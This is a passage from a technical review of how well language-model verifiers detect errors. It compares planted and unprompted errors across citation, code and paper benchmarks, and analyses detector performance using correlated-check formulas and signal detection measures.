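The benefit may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, rather than from using a different model. Across all sessions with the same instructions, GPT-5.4 found an average of 39.8% of the errors and Claude found 27.1%. To account for this, Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 documents where no session had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of 4.1 percentage points that is not statistically significant (interval −2.1 to 10.3).

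Claude may have scored low because it was bad at finding the errors it had planted, or because it was a weaker reviewer overall. With only one generator, we can't separate these explanations. If GPT-5.4 had also planted errors, the four combinations of generator and reviewer would have given an estimate of δ. The results by document type don't suggest that Claude was generally weak at finding its own errors. It had the best score of any reviewer on code, taking false alarms into account, but did worse than all the outside reviewers on tutorials.

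The records also have problems. Song excluded 14 failed calls and one complete run in which Claude reviewed its work in the original conversation. The run was excluded because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved them. These exclusions don't seem to affect the main comparison, which used other runs. But the remaining Claude reviews have no raw output to check against. Their results also varied, with three runs under the same conditions finding 56, 37 and 29 errors.

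The scoring may also have been unfair to Claude. A program gave credit partly for keywords shared with the Korean answer key, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English. Song then repeated the main comparison using published results from another benchmark, where adding a second model raised the catch rate by only 0.5 points (interval −1.2 to 2.2). That test used older models and a different task, so it neither confirms nor refutes the result.

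### Shared blind spots and repeated checks

Developers often have a detector check an answer several times and accept the answer only if it passes every check. How well this works depends on whether the checks miss the same errors. If each check has a 20% chance of missing any given error, independently of the other checks, all three of three checks will miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the errors on average.

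Now suppose the detector always catches half of the errors and misses each of the others 40% of the time. A single check still misses 20% on average. But the errors that survive it are all of the harder kind, so each later check misses 40% of those that remain. Three checks leave 3.2% of the errors (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), four times as many as before.

The table compares these cases with an extreme one, in which the detector never catches a fifth of the errors and always catches the rest:

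| Number of checks | Every error missed 20% of the time | Half always caught, half missed 40% of the time | A fifth never caught, the rest always caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3.2% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 20% |

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* gives the general formula. If α is the probability that a check misses a particular error, and α varies from one error to another, then

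share of errors left after k checks = average of αᵏ over all the errors

Two sets of errors can have the same average α and still behave very differently, because the errors with a high α dominate the average as k grows. The correlation between two checks of the same error measures how much this matters:

ρ = variance of α / (ᾱ(1 − ᾱ)), where ᾱ is the average of α

In the table, ρ is 0 in the first case, 0.25 in the second and 1 in the third. If the detector never catches some of the errors, repeating the check will not remove them. For example, if half of the answers are wrong before checking and the detector can never catch a fifth of those, at most 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 83% of the accepted answers will be right.

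Even a moderate correlation makes a large difference. In the paper's main example, half of the answers are wrong, a check catches 70% of the errors on average, and ρ is 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times the 0.24% expected if the checks were independent. After ten checks, the error rate among accepted answers is about 3,000 times the rate expected with independent checks.

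False alarms make things worse, because right answers also have to pass every check. In another example, a check accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share of accepted answers that are right reaches 79% after five checks but falls to 62% after 20. By then the checks have rejected most of the right answers, and the remaining wrong answers are ones that nearly always pass.

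The paper tests its formulas only on simulated data, so the size of ρ for real detectors is unknown. Estimating ρ takes only two verdicts on each error in a set of the generator's own mistakes. Finding out whether some errors are truly undetectable takes many more. One simulation had two versions, with an α of 1 for a tenth of the errors in the first and 0.97 for a tenth in the second. The two looked almost the same after five checks per error, and telling them apart took 50. With enough checks, the detector would catch every error in the second version but would always miss a tenth of them in the first.

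The formula assumes that all the checks come from one detector, or from detectors that tend to miss the same errors. A different detector may have a low α for the errors that the original one misses, which is why the paper recommends changing the model, or using a different kind of evidence, rather than adding more checks. Song's data suggest that changing the model has a limited benefit. If Claude and GPT-5.4 had missed errors independently, they would have had about 54 misses in common among the 150 errors. They had 65 in common, and a review by Gemini 2.5 Pro found only two of those.

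## How do model-made errors compare with errors made by people or by fixed rules?

Most of the comparisons so far have been between errors made by different models. Errors can also come from people or from simple programs that follow fixed rules. If detectors miss more errors from models than from these other sources, model-made errors may be hard to detect in general. Researchers have compared the sources for citations and for computer code, and the results seem to conflict at first. False citations written by a model were harder to catch than other false citations, but bugs in model-written code were easier to catch than bugs in human code.

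### False citations from four sources

The false references in HALLMARK, the citation benchmark by Kim and colleagues, come from four sources. Rules produced the largest group by changing part of a genuine reference, for example by swapping in another paper's authors. Templates combined invented details, or attached them to the DOI (the permanent identifier) of a real publication. GPT-5.1 wrote a third group when Kim and colleagues asked it for plausible but fictional references. Audits found the last group in published papers.

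These are the shares that three detectors flagged in one of the public sets:

| Source | References | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 410 | 84.6% | 86.6% | 93.7% |
| Templates | 60 | 100% | 91.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, on request | 90 | 65.6% | 73.0% | 72.2% |
| Published papers | 46 | 89.1% | 97.8% | 93.5% |
| Genuine references (false alarms) | 513 | 41.1% | 53.3% | 70.2% |

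All three detectors did worst on the fake references that GPT-5.1 wrote. GPT-5.1's own catch rate was 19 percentage points lower on these than on the rule-made ones, a gap of about 3.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 72.2% of GPT-5.1's fake references and 70.2% of the genuine ones, so it could hardly tell them apart.

GPT-5.1 caught fewer of the references it had written than the other detectors did, but it also caught fewer of the rule-made ones. The odds of detecting a model-written reference were 0.35 times the odds for a rule-made one with GPT-5.1, 0.42 times with Qwen3-235B and 0.17 times with DeepSeek-V3.2 (calculated from the table). GPT-5.1's drop was between the other two, so there is no sign that it was unusually bad at detecting its own errors.

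The types of error differ between sources, although the detectors, instructions and field of research are the same. The rules produced some very easy errors, such as a publication year in the future or an author called John Doe. GPT-5.1 caught all 148 false references of the four types that take only one check. Even if all 148 came from the rules, removing them would lower its catch rate on the rule-made group only to 76%, still well above 65.6%.

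The rules also produced the types of error that were hardest to detect. GPT-5.1 caught only 45% of the references that gave a real paper the wrong authors, and 58% of those with a title off by a word or two, such as "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need". According to Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.1's own references were of three other types: a wholly invented paper, an invented title with real authors, and an invented DOI. Across all sources, it caught at least 74% of each of these types. If difficulty depended only on type, GPT-5.1 would therefore have caught at least 74% of its own references, but it caught 65.6%.

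However, the published counts don't fit this description. GPT-5.1 missed 31 of its 90 references, but its catch rates imply only about 20 misses among the three types across all sources. At least about ten of the missed references must therefore be of other types, possibly the hard ones. Without a catch rate for each type within each source, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the types and how much from GPT-5.1 writing more convincing fakes.

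Some of the "false" references may also be real. When asked to invent a paper, GPT-5.1 sometimes named one that exists. A filter removed about 12% of its output for this reason, but a later audit still found 23 real papers among the remaining 113 references. GPT-5.1 had flagged 43.5% of those 23. Any real papers among the other 90 would unfairly lower the catch rate, but nearly half of the 90 would have to be real to explain the whole gap between this group and the rule-made group.

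### Unprompted false citations

The references from published papers are probably closer to unprompted errors, since many must have come from a model that someone was using to compile a correct bibliography. Each of the three detectors caught at least 89% of them. One reason may be that these references usually contain several errors. Across the public sets, 79% had more than one wrong field, compared with 13% of the rule-made references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 95% of false references with several wrong fields and 88% of those with one.

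Another reason is that these references are in the benchmark only because an audit found them. This selection leaves out errors that nobody noticed, which is the opposite of what an easy-error filter does.

Kim and colleagues also used a collection without this bias, which William Walters and Esther Wilder created in 2023. Walters and Wilder had two versions of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write 84 short literature reviews. They then checked all 636 citations by hand. Kim and colleagues used most of the references to journal articles, 169 of them false and 172 valid.

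GPT-5.1 caught 85% of these unprompted false references, compared with 66% of the ones it had written on request. It also raised fewer false alarms (28.5%). The comparison is loose, because the ChatGPT references come from older generators and cover subjects from the humanities to the natural sciences. Most of them also cite wholly invented papers, and GPT-5.1 caught 96% of those but only 3 of the 12 that gave a real paper the wrong authors.

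Detection also depended on which version of ChatGPT wrote the references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 94% of the false references from GPT-3.5 but only 58% of those from GPT-4, which invented fewer papers and more often got the details of real ones wrong. Zhou and colleagues also found that stronger models' errors in mathematics were harder to catch.

In HALLMARK, the false citations that GPT-5.1 invented on request were hard to catch, but those that models produced unprompted ranged from very easy to very hard. These results therefore don't show that model-made false citations are hard to catch in general.

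### Bugs that tests miss

Programs are often checked by running them, without reading the code. Each test gives the program an input and compares its output with the correct one. A set of tests, called a test suite, catches a bug if at least one output is wrong.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, found that test suites relying mainly on language models missed bugs in human-written programs much more often than bugs in model-written ones. They also mapped the bugs with principal component analysis, which condenses many measurements into a few. The model-made bugs formed tight clusters, while the human-made ones were widely scattered. Ma and colleagues conclude that models write tests for the mistakes that models tend to make and neglect other mistakes that people make.

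The comparison uses the same test suites for model-written and human-written programs, but the bugs may differ in how often they cause a wrong output. Almost any suite will catch a program that fails on half of all inputs. If human bugs cause failures less often, even a suite with no bias towards catching model-made bugs would miss more of them. Running human-written suites on both kinds of program would help to separate this explanation from bias in the suites.

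Such test suites can miss model-made bugs too. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed the tests in LiveCodeBench, a popular coding benchmark, and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming website with its own tests. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of the solutions to hard ones.

Adding more tests of the same kind helps less and less, because they tend to catch the same bugs. Ma and colleagues estimate the limit as

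share of bugs caught by a very large suite ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

If the average probability that one test catches a bug (p) is 0.2 and the average correlation between tests (ρ) is 0.1, even an unlimited number of tests would catch only 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% of the bugs. Checking an answer repeatedly with one detector is limited in the same way.

Many of the missed bugs in people's programs escaped only because no test used the right input, and better tests find them. On problems from the contest site AtCoder, 100 tests with random inputs caught 83% of the wrong programs people submitted. Ma and colleagues then had a model design tests after studying people's correct and failed solutions, and 50 of these tests caught 94%.

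### Why reading and running can disagree

A function that averages two whole numbers by adding them and dividing by two works until the sum is too large for the computer to store in the space provided. An experienced reader may spot this error immediately, but tests with small numbers will never reveal it. A program built on a plausible but wrong formula may fool a reader and still fail nearly every test.

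A bug is hard to notice by reading when the code looks right, and hard to catch by testing when it rarely makes the program go wrong. A model-made bug could easily be harder to notice by reading but easier to catch by testing, so the results for citations and code don't have to conflict.

Citations can be tested by looking them up. The language models in HALLMARK's main comparison had no database and judged each reference from memory, so they could mistake a realistic invention for a real paper. A lookup finds no such paper, however convincing the title. Kim and colleagues built a lookup tool that caught all 139 wholly invented papers from ChatGPT. But it caught only 3 of the 12 references with the wrong authors, because it usually found the real paper by its title and accepted it without checking the authors again.

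The two studies also differ in how the errors arose. GPT-5.1 invented its false references on request, while the model-made bugs in Ma and colleagues' study apparently came from failed attempts to solve a problem.

### Models imitating students' bugs

Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, asked five models to write faulty programs like those a beginner might submit. They used 37 exercises from an introductory course and real submissions from 410 students. Every program had to compile (be valid enough for the computer to run) but contain a logical error. The models had to include exactly one such error per program, while the students' programs could contain several.

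Two of the researchers then rated 205 student programs and 196 by Claude Sonnet 4, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how authentic the mistake seemed, Claude's programs averaged 4.27 and the students' 3.78. The researchers also sorted the errors:

| Kind of error | Students | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Boundary case, such as being off by one | 12.2% | 21.9% |
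| Misunderstanding of the task or method | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Wrong use of a built-in function | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Endless loop, variable scope or data type | 10.8% | 1.0% |
| Other, including several errors at once | 28.3% | 7.1% |

Two kinds of error make up 68% of Claude's programs but 37% of the students'. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that model-made bugs cluster, but the instruction to include one error must explain part of it. That instruction probably also partly explains the ratings, because the scale gave higher scores to programs with a single recognisable misconception. Both groups had the same exercises and raters, but the number of errors differed.

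The raters thought that students had written 83.7% of Claude's programs. Keramati and colleagues take this as a sign that Claude's programs are hard to tell apart from students' programs, but they don't report how often the raters recognised the students' programs as student work. If the raters answered "student" for nearly every program, the figure would be weak evidence that they couldn't tell the difference.

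The bugs' resemblance to students' work also varied by model. Keramati and colleagues counted the structural changes needed to turn each model's program into the most similar student program. With the best instructions for each model, the average was 16 changes for Claude Sonnet 4 and 81 for GPT-5. The models' programs were less like students' on the exercises with the most submissions, which were probably the harder ones.

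Nobody tested how easy these bugs are to detect, and a more plausible bug isn't necessarily harder to find. The number of errors could matter more. If a detector notices each error 40% of the time, independently of the others, it will reject 40% of programs with one error and 78% of programs with three. A model's program with a single error could therefore be harder to reject than a student's program with several, even if each error were equally easy to notice.

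### Human and model bugs in the same programs

*Tricky²* (Granger, Khati and colleagues, 2026) provides better material for a direct comparison. The collection starts with 3,043 faulty programs that people submitted to programming contests and 1,361 corrected programs. GPT-5 and a smaller open model from OpenAI each added one bug to every program. The collection therefore has programs with a human bug, a model-made bug or both, all for the same contest problems and with the same tests.

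The main result so far is about repair. A model repaired programs with either a human or a model-made bug more often than programs with both, in a trial with 45 programs of each kind. It repaired none of the 15 C++ programs with both. Granger and colleagues suggest that human and model-made bugs interact in ways that make them harder to fix.

But a program with both bugs needs two repairs, so we would expect a lower success rate even if the bugs didn't interact. If the model fixed each bug 40% of the time, independently, it would fully repair 16% of the programs with both, and it would fail on all 15 about 7% of the time. Programs with two human bugs, or two model-made ones, would be a fairer comparison.

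The trial doesn't establish whether the human or the model-made bugs are easier to detect. Granger and colleagues checked that the altered programs compile, but not that each new bug changes what the program does, so anyone using the collection to compare the two kinds of bug would first have to run the tests on every program.

### Can planted errors stand in for unprompted ones?

In 2024, OpenAI used planted errors to train CriticGPT to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. According to *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, trainers inserted bugs by hand and then wrote feedback as if they had just discovered them. They could then easily tell which of several critiques had found the bug.

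*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports that CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although some reviewers lacked the necessary expertise. Every detector had the same bugs to find, so this was a fair comparison of the detectors, but not of different sources of error. OpenAI also studied bugs that ChatGPT had made without being asked to.

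There is reason to expect planted errors to be easier to detect than unprompted ones, especially for a detector that resembles the generator. A model that plants an error usually starts from the correct version and can identify its change as wrong. When it makes an error unprompted, it has usually treated the wrong version as correct, and a detector with similar knowledge may do the same. In FLAWS, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were not particularly weak at detecting errors they had planted themselves, but they could still be weak at detecting their own unprompted ones.

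Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested whether learning to recognise planted errors helps a model recognise errors that nobody planted. They trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training solutions, a program inserted one to four wrong steps, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.

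The wrong steps imitated mistakes that models make, such as forgetting to carry a digit. To check the resemblance in multiplication, Wu and colleagues collected 100 unprompted errors from each model and had the program generate 10,000 wrong versions of each step where an error occurred. Depending on the model, 95% to 99% of the real errors exactly matched at least one generated version.

They then gave the trained models solutions that broke off just after an error. The unprompted errors came from a copy of the same model that had trained only on correct solutions. These are three of the results:

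| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Unprompted errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The models didn't always fix the errors they recognised. In multiplication, Qwen2.5-Math corrected 99% of the planted errors but only 40% of the unprompted ones. The training raised final accuracy by less than 5 percentage points in multiplication. In Sudoku it raised accuracy by about 10 points for two of the models and not at all for Gemma-3.

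The Sudoku result is the most striking, but multiplication is the only task where Wu and colleagues checked how well the planted errors matched unprompted ones. Gemma-3's drop from 83% to 20% is therefore better evidence that planted errors can match unprompted ones in content and still be much easier to recognise.

A likely reason is that the program, which chose steps at random, often put a wrong result in a step that the model could do correctly. The model's own errors are in steps it has already got wrong once, and it may get them wrong again when checking. The models often reported a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step, which supports this explanation.

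This may not apply to every detector, because the detector and the generator were nearly the same model. A stronger or unrelated detector might find both kinds of error equally easy to detect. The detectors had also been trained on planted errors, which would have widened the gap between the two kinds. Still, making planted errors look like real ones is evidently not enough if the two occur in different places.

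Confirmed mistakes in real papers are an alternative to planted ones. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), Son, Hong and colleagues introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors in 83 papers. They searched withdrawn preprints and comments on PubPeer, where readers point out problems in published research. They kept only errors that the papers' authors had admitted and that a reader could identify from the paper alone.

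The best of the ten models tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported were among the listed errors. Stronger models have since replaced these, so the figures are weak evidence about current detectors. The 6.1% may also be too low, because the scoring counted every unlisted problem as a false alarm.

Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1% of the real errors in SPOT, compared with 23.4% of the errors it had planted itself in FLAWS and 13.6% of those GPT-5 had planted. The lower rate on SPOT may reflect the types of error it contains rather than real errors being harder to find. Twenty-seven of SPOT's errors are duplicated or manipulated images, which FLAWS doesn't have because its generators changed only the text. Neither Gemini nor o3 found any of these, even in four attempts. On the 48 SPOT errors that don't depend on figures, Gemini found 13.7%, almost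 the same as its rate on GPT-5's planted errors.

The match could still be a coincidence. SPOT covers ten fields of science, and its scoring requires a detector to both locate an error and describe it correctly. Many of its errors had got past the papers' authors and peer reviewers, so they are probably harder to detect than most mistakes. But somebody eventually found every one of them, so SPOT leaves out the mistakes that are hardest to find.

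Planted errors are more useful for comparing detectors than for predicting how many real errors a detector will catch. In HALLMARK, GPT-5.1 caught a smaller share than the other two detectors in three of the four groups, but its catch rate ranged from 66% to 100% depending on the source. Ranking detectors by catch rate also needs care, because GPT-5.1 raised the fewest false alarms.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rank in opposite orders in FLAWS and in Pandit and colleagues' study, which suggests that comparing generators is riskier. None of these studies ran a direct test, in which the same models would make both planted and unprompted errors on the same tasks.

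## Is the error hard to see, or is the detector too trusting?

Comparing generators by catch rate doesn't explain why a detector missed an error. The wrong answer may have looked just like a right one, or it may have looked suspicious but not enough to flag. Zhou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o check Qwen2.5-72B's answers to questions about short texts and graduate-level science. Both detectors caught fewer than half of the errors. Qwen2.5-7B, the smaller model, caught more than GPT-4o but also rejected more right answers. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when right and wrong answers counted equally.

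### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory, which researchers developed to study perception, treats a detector as if it gave every answer a suspicion score and flagged those above a threshold. In the standard version, the scores of right answers follow a normal curve, and those of wrong answers follow another with the same spread but a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the detector's discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"):

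d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z gives the point on a standard normal curve below which a given share of values lies, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. A d′ of 0 means that the detector flags right and wrong answers equally often. The threshold has its own measure, the criterion:

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A detector with a positive c is biased against flagging, and one with a negative c is biased toward it. At c = 0, the miss rate equals the false alarm rate.

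Suppose a detector catches 68% of generator A's errors and flags 20% of A's right answers. For generator B, the figures are 50% and 7%.

- A: d′ = 0.47 − (−0.84) = 1.31, and c = 0.19
- B: d′ = 0 − (−1.48) = 1.48, and c = 0.74

The detector misses more of B's errors, but it separates B's right and wrong answers slightly better. If stricter instructions raised its false alarm rate on B's answers to 20% without changing d′, it would catch 74% of B's errors, compared with 68% of A's.

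B may have a higher c because it writes more polished answers, so that all of them, right and wrong, look less suspicious. The higher c doesn't imply that the detector applies a special rule to B, since it usually isn't told who wrote an answer. We can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the answers look less suspicious or the threshold has changed, but stricter instructions could help in both cases. If d′ is low, stricter instructions only exchange missed errors for false alarms, and catching more errors without adding false alarms requires better discrimination.

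### How easily the threshold moves

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) moved the threshold by changing how an assistant described its work. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against customers' requirements and a set of reviews. In one of the 19 tasks, the customer wanted a cheap French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The flawed recommendation was an expensive restaurant, although a review complained about an $80 meal for two. Chen and colleagues kept the recommendation and reviews the same and changed only what the assistant said about the checks it had made.

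With no account, the detectors caught 99% of the flawed recommendations and wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. With a detailed account, they caught all the flawed ones but rejected 60% of the good ones. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70% because the detectors had become more suspicious (c fell from −0.94 to −1.59). They had not become worse at telling good recommendations from bad (d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66).

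The second d′ is unreliable, though, because the detectors caught every flawed recommendation and z(1) is infinite. Chen and colleagues used a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of items. With about 285 judgements of flawed recommendations, the correction turns a hit rate of 100% into 99.8%. With ten times as many judgements, it would give 99.98%, and d′ would be about 3.3. The experiment therefore shows a large change in threshold but provides little evidence about changes in discrimination.

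The effect also differed between models. With the most elaborate account instead of none, false alarms rose from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-Next-80B, but only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% for two Claude Opus models. Since false alarms rose for all three models, work that looks thorough evidently doesn't always make a detector more trusting.

A detector's earlier work can make it more lenient. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, three open models judged mathematical solutions, either directly or after checking and repairing an unrelated solution. The earlier work lowered Ministral-3-14B's catch rate from 96.9% to 95.7% and its false alarm rate from 69.1% to 62.6%. These rates imply that its sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, from 1.37 to 1.40, while its criterion (c) rose from −1.18 to −1.02. Judging by the catch rate alone, the errors would seem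 to have become slightly harder to detect, although the solutions were the same.

The threshold, c, became more lenient in all 15 combinations of the three models and five wordings of the instructions. No change in discrimination, d′, was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement. The standard error of a change in d′ was exactly twice that of a change in c, because c is half of a sum and d′ is a whole difference.

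### The fall from 68% to 17%

The same reasoning applies to Zhou and colleagues' most striking result, in which Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors in mathematics but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Suppose that it flagged 20% of Llama's right answers, which gives a d′ of 1.31. For the same d′ on Qwen3-32B's answers, the false alarm rate would have to satisfy

z(false alarm rate) = z(0.17) − 1.31 = −0.95 − 1.31 = −2.26

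which is a rate of about 1.2%. If the rate for Llama were 30%, the rate for Qwen3-32B would have to be about 2.6%, and if it were 10%, about 0.3%.

Detectors in the study mostly accepted more than 70% of right answers, and acceptance approached 100% for the strongest generators. False alarms therefore did become rarer as generators got stronger, so a change in threshold probably explains part of the fall in the catch rate. How much it explains depends on how close to 100% the acceptance rate came:

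| False alarm rate on Qwen3-32B's right answers | d′ with a catch rate of 17% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.69 |
| 3% | 0.93 |
| 1.2% | 1.31 |

Acceptance rates of 95% and 98.8% are both close to 100%, but at 95% discrimination would be about half of what it was for Llama, while at 98.8% it would be unchanged.

The choice of problems makes it less likely that the detectors' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was unchanged. Zhou and colleagues measured acceptance of right answers on problems that every generator had solved at least once, which leaves out the hardest problems. They measured catch rates on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, which leaves out the easiest. Detectors also reject more right answers to hard problems, often because they get those problems wrong themselves.

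For example, GPT-4o rejected a correct solution from Qwen2.5-3B to one of the hard problems. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks either of the two balls that now share a colour, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B gave this answer, but GPT-4o counted only one particular ball as a match and got 1/5.

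The false alarm rate was therefore probably higher on the harder problems, which supplied the wrong answers, than the reported acceptance rates imply. Equal discrimination would require a false alarm rate of about 1% on those problems. The results suggest that detectors are both more trusting of the strong generator's answers and worse at telling which of them are wrong.

### When the equal-spread assumption fails

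All these calculations assume that the suspicion scores of right and wrong answers have the same spread. But some wrong answers contradict themselves while others look flawless, so the scores of wrong answers may vary more than those of right answers. In that case, d′ changes with the threshold even if the two score distributions stay the same.

The assumption of equal spreads matters a great deal for the fall from 68% to 17%. Suppose again that the false alarm rate was 20% for Llama and that only the threshold differed for Qwen3-32B. The false alarm rate for Qwen3-32B would then have to be 1.2% with equal spreads, 0.15% if the scores of wrong answers had 1.5 times the spread of right ones, and 3.3% if they had 0.7 times the spread. If the scores of wrong answers do vary more, a change of threshold alone is even less likely to explain the fall.

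Comparing whole receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves avoids the assumption. An ROC curve plots the catch rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a random right one. With equal spreads, the d′ values of 1.31 and 1.48 in the invented example correspond to areas of 0.82 and 0.85.

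If one generator's curve lies above the other's everywhere, the detector separates that generator's right and wrong answers better at any threshold. If the curves cross, the result depends on how many false alarms the user will tolerate, which the area under each curve doesn't show.

A yes-or-no verdict gives only one point on the curve, so the detector must also give a graded score. Asking for its confidence may not work. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-Next-80B's average stated confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Repeated verdicts are an alternative. The study of earlier audits and repairs collected eight verdicts on each solution, and the number of flags, from 0 to 8, could serve as a suspicion score.

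Moving the threshold by changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, could also change discrimination. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models on factual questions in 168,000 trials and found that temperature affected both. Points collected at different temperatures may therefore belong to different curves.

ROC curves can also mislead if the right and wrong answers come from different problems. *Token-Level Verification under Controlled Evaluation* (2026) examined detectors that use a model's uncertainty about its own words. Their AUROC was above 0.80 in loosely controlled tests but fell to between 0.60 and 0.75 when right and wrong answers to the same hard mathematics problem were compared. This is probably because such a detector can partly recognise hard problems, which produce most of the wrong answers, without recognising which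 answers to a given problem are wrong.

### Balanced accuracy and verifier gain

Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of right answers that the detector accepts. Verifier gain, which Lu and colleagues introduced, measures how much checking improves the answers that remain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

They call the first term precision. The measures disagree about the invented generators:

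| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 68% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 7% |
| d′ | 1.31 | 1.48 |
| Balanced accuracy | 74% | 71.5% |
| Verifier gain if half of the answers are right | 21 points | 15 points |
| Verifier gain if 90% of the answers are right | 6 points | 4 points |

Balanced accuracy is higher for A because the detector's threshold is nearly ideal for A's answers and too high for B's. Assuming equal spreads, the best threshold for each would give 74% for A and 77% for B. Balanced accuracy can therefore change even when discrimination does not. Ministral-3-14B's balanced accuracy rose by 2.6 points after the earlier audit and repair, although its d′ hardly changed.

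Balanced accuracy can fall below the 50% that guessing would give. Zhou and colleagues found this on the hardest reasoning questions, some of which have only three possible answers. Suppose a detector always solves such a question wrongly and rejects any answer that differs from its own. It rejects every right answer. It also rejects about half of the wrong answers, because when the generator is wrong, it picks the other wrong option about half the time. The detector's catch rate of about 50% looks respectable, but its balanced accuracy is only about 25%.

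Verifier gain is more useful for deciding whether to use a detector, but it depends heavily on the generator's accuracy. If 90% of the answers are already right, even perfect checking can add only 10 points. A small gain for a strong generator therefore doesn't show that its errors are hard to detect. When GPT-4o checked Qwen3-4B's answers to 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 93.8% to 95.4%, a gain of 1.6 points out of a possible 6.2.

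Lu and colleagues intended verifier gain to predict the benefit of resampling, where the generator keeps answering until the detector accepts. They tested this on 144 pairs of models, with up to ten attempts per problem, and the predicted and actual gains were closely correlated. But the formula can overstate the benefit. Suppose a generator always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The detector accepts every right answer and catches 90% of wrong ones. Of 100 first answers, it accepts 50 right ones and 5 wrong ones, so 91% of the accepted answers are right and verifier gain is 41 points. Resampling would gain nothing, because the generator never solves the remaining problems, however many attempts it makes.

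The formula assumes that the generator has some chance of solving each problem, which rules out this extreme case. A milder version remains when that chance is small. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by calculating the share of accepted answers that are right for each problem, then averaging those shares across problems.

### Top-k scores

FLAWS asks for a ranked list of suspicious passages instead of a verdict, so a detector's willingness to flag affects the length of its list. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro's 448 planted errors:

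| Detector | Passages listed on average | Found at k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.6 | 10.3% | 21.9% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 7.8 | 6.7% | 19.9% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.4 | 5.8% | 14.3% | 25.0% |
| Grok 4 | 4.9 | 10.5% | 18.3% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 7.6% | 19.0% | 23.4% |

DeepSeek's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores differ by less than a point at k = 3 and by 16 points at k = 10. Gemini's lists were usually too short for the higher limit to make much difference. Xi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 and DeepSeek might have scored even higher with a limit above ten, since their lists often came close to ten items.

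A detector that lists more passages is more likely to include the error, even if it picks passages at random. If a paper has 100 passages and three of them count as the error, four random picks include at least one of the three 12% of the time, and nine picks do so 25% of the time. Comparing only the top k passages from each detector, with k small enough that every detector listed at least k, removes most of this advantage.

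The scores at k = 1 also help explain the gap between the two generators. The detectors nearly always listed at least one passage, so this score depends on which passage they ranked as most suspicious and hardly at all on their threshold for flagging passages. The gap in log-odds was almost the same at k = 1 as at k = 10. If the detectors had merely applied a higher threshold to the papers with GPT-5's errors, the gap should have largely disappeared at k = 1. GPT-5's errors seem instead to have stood out less from the rest of the paper.

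### Tests without correct items

FLAWS provides no false alarm rate because a false alarm is a flag on something correct, and every paper in the test contains a planted error. The other passages a detector flags can't simply be counted as false alarms, since some may contain real mistakes.

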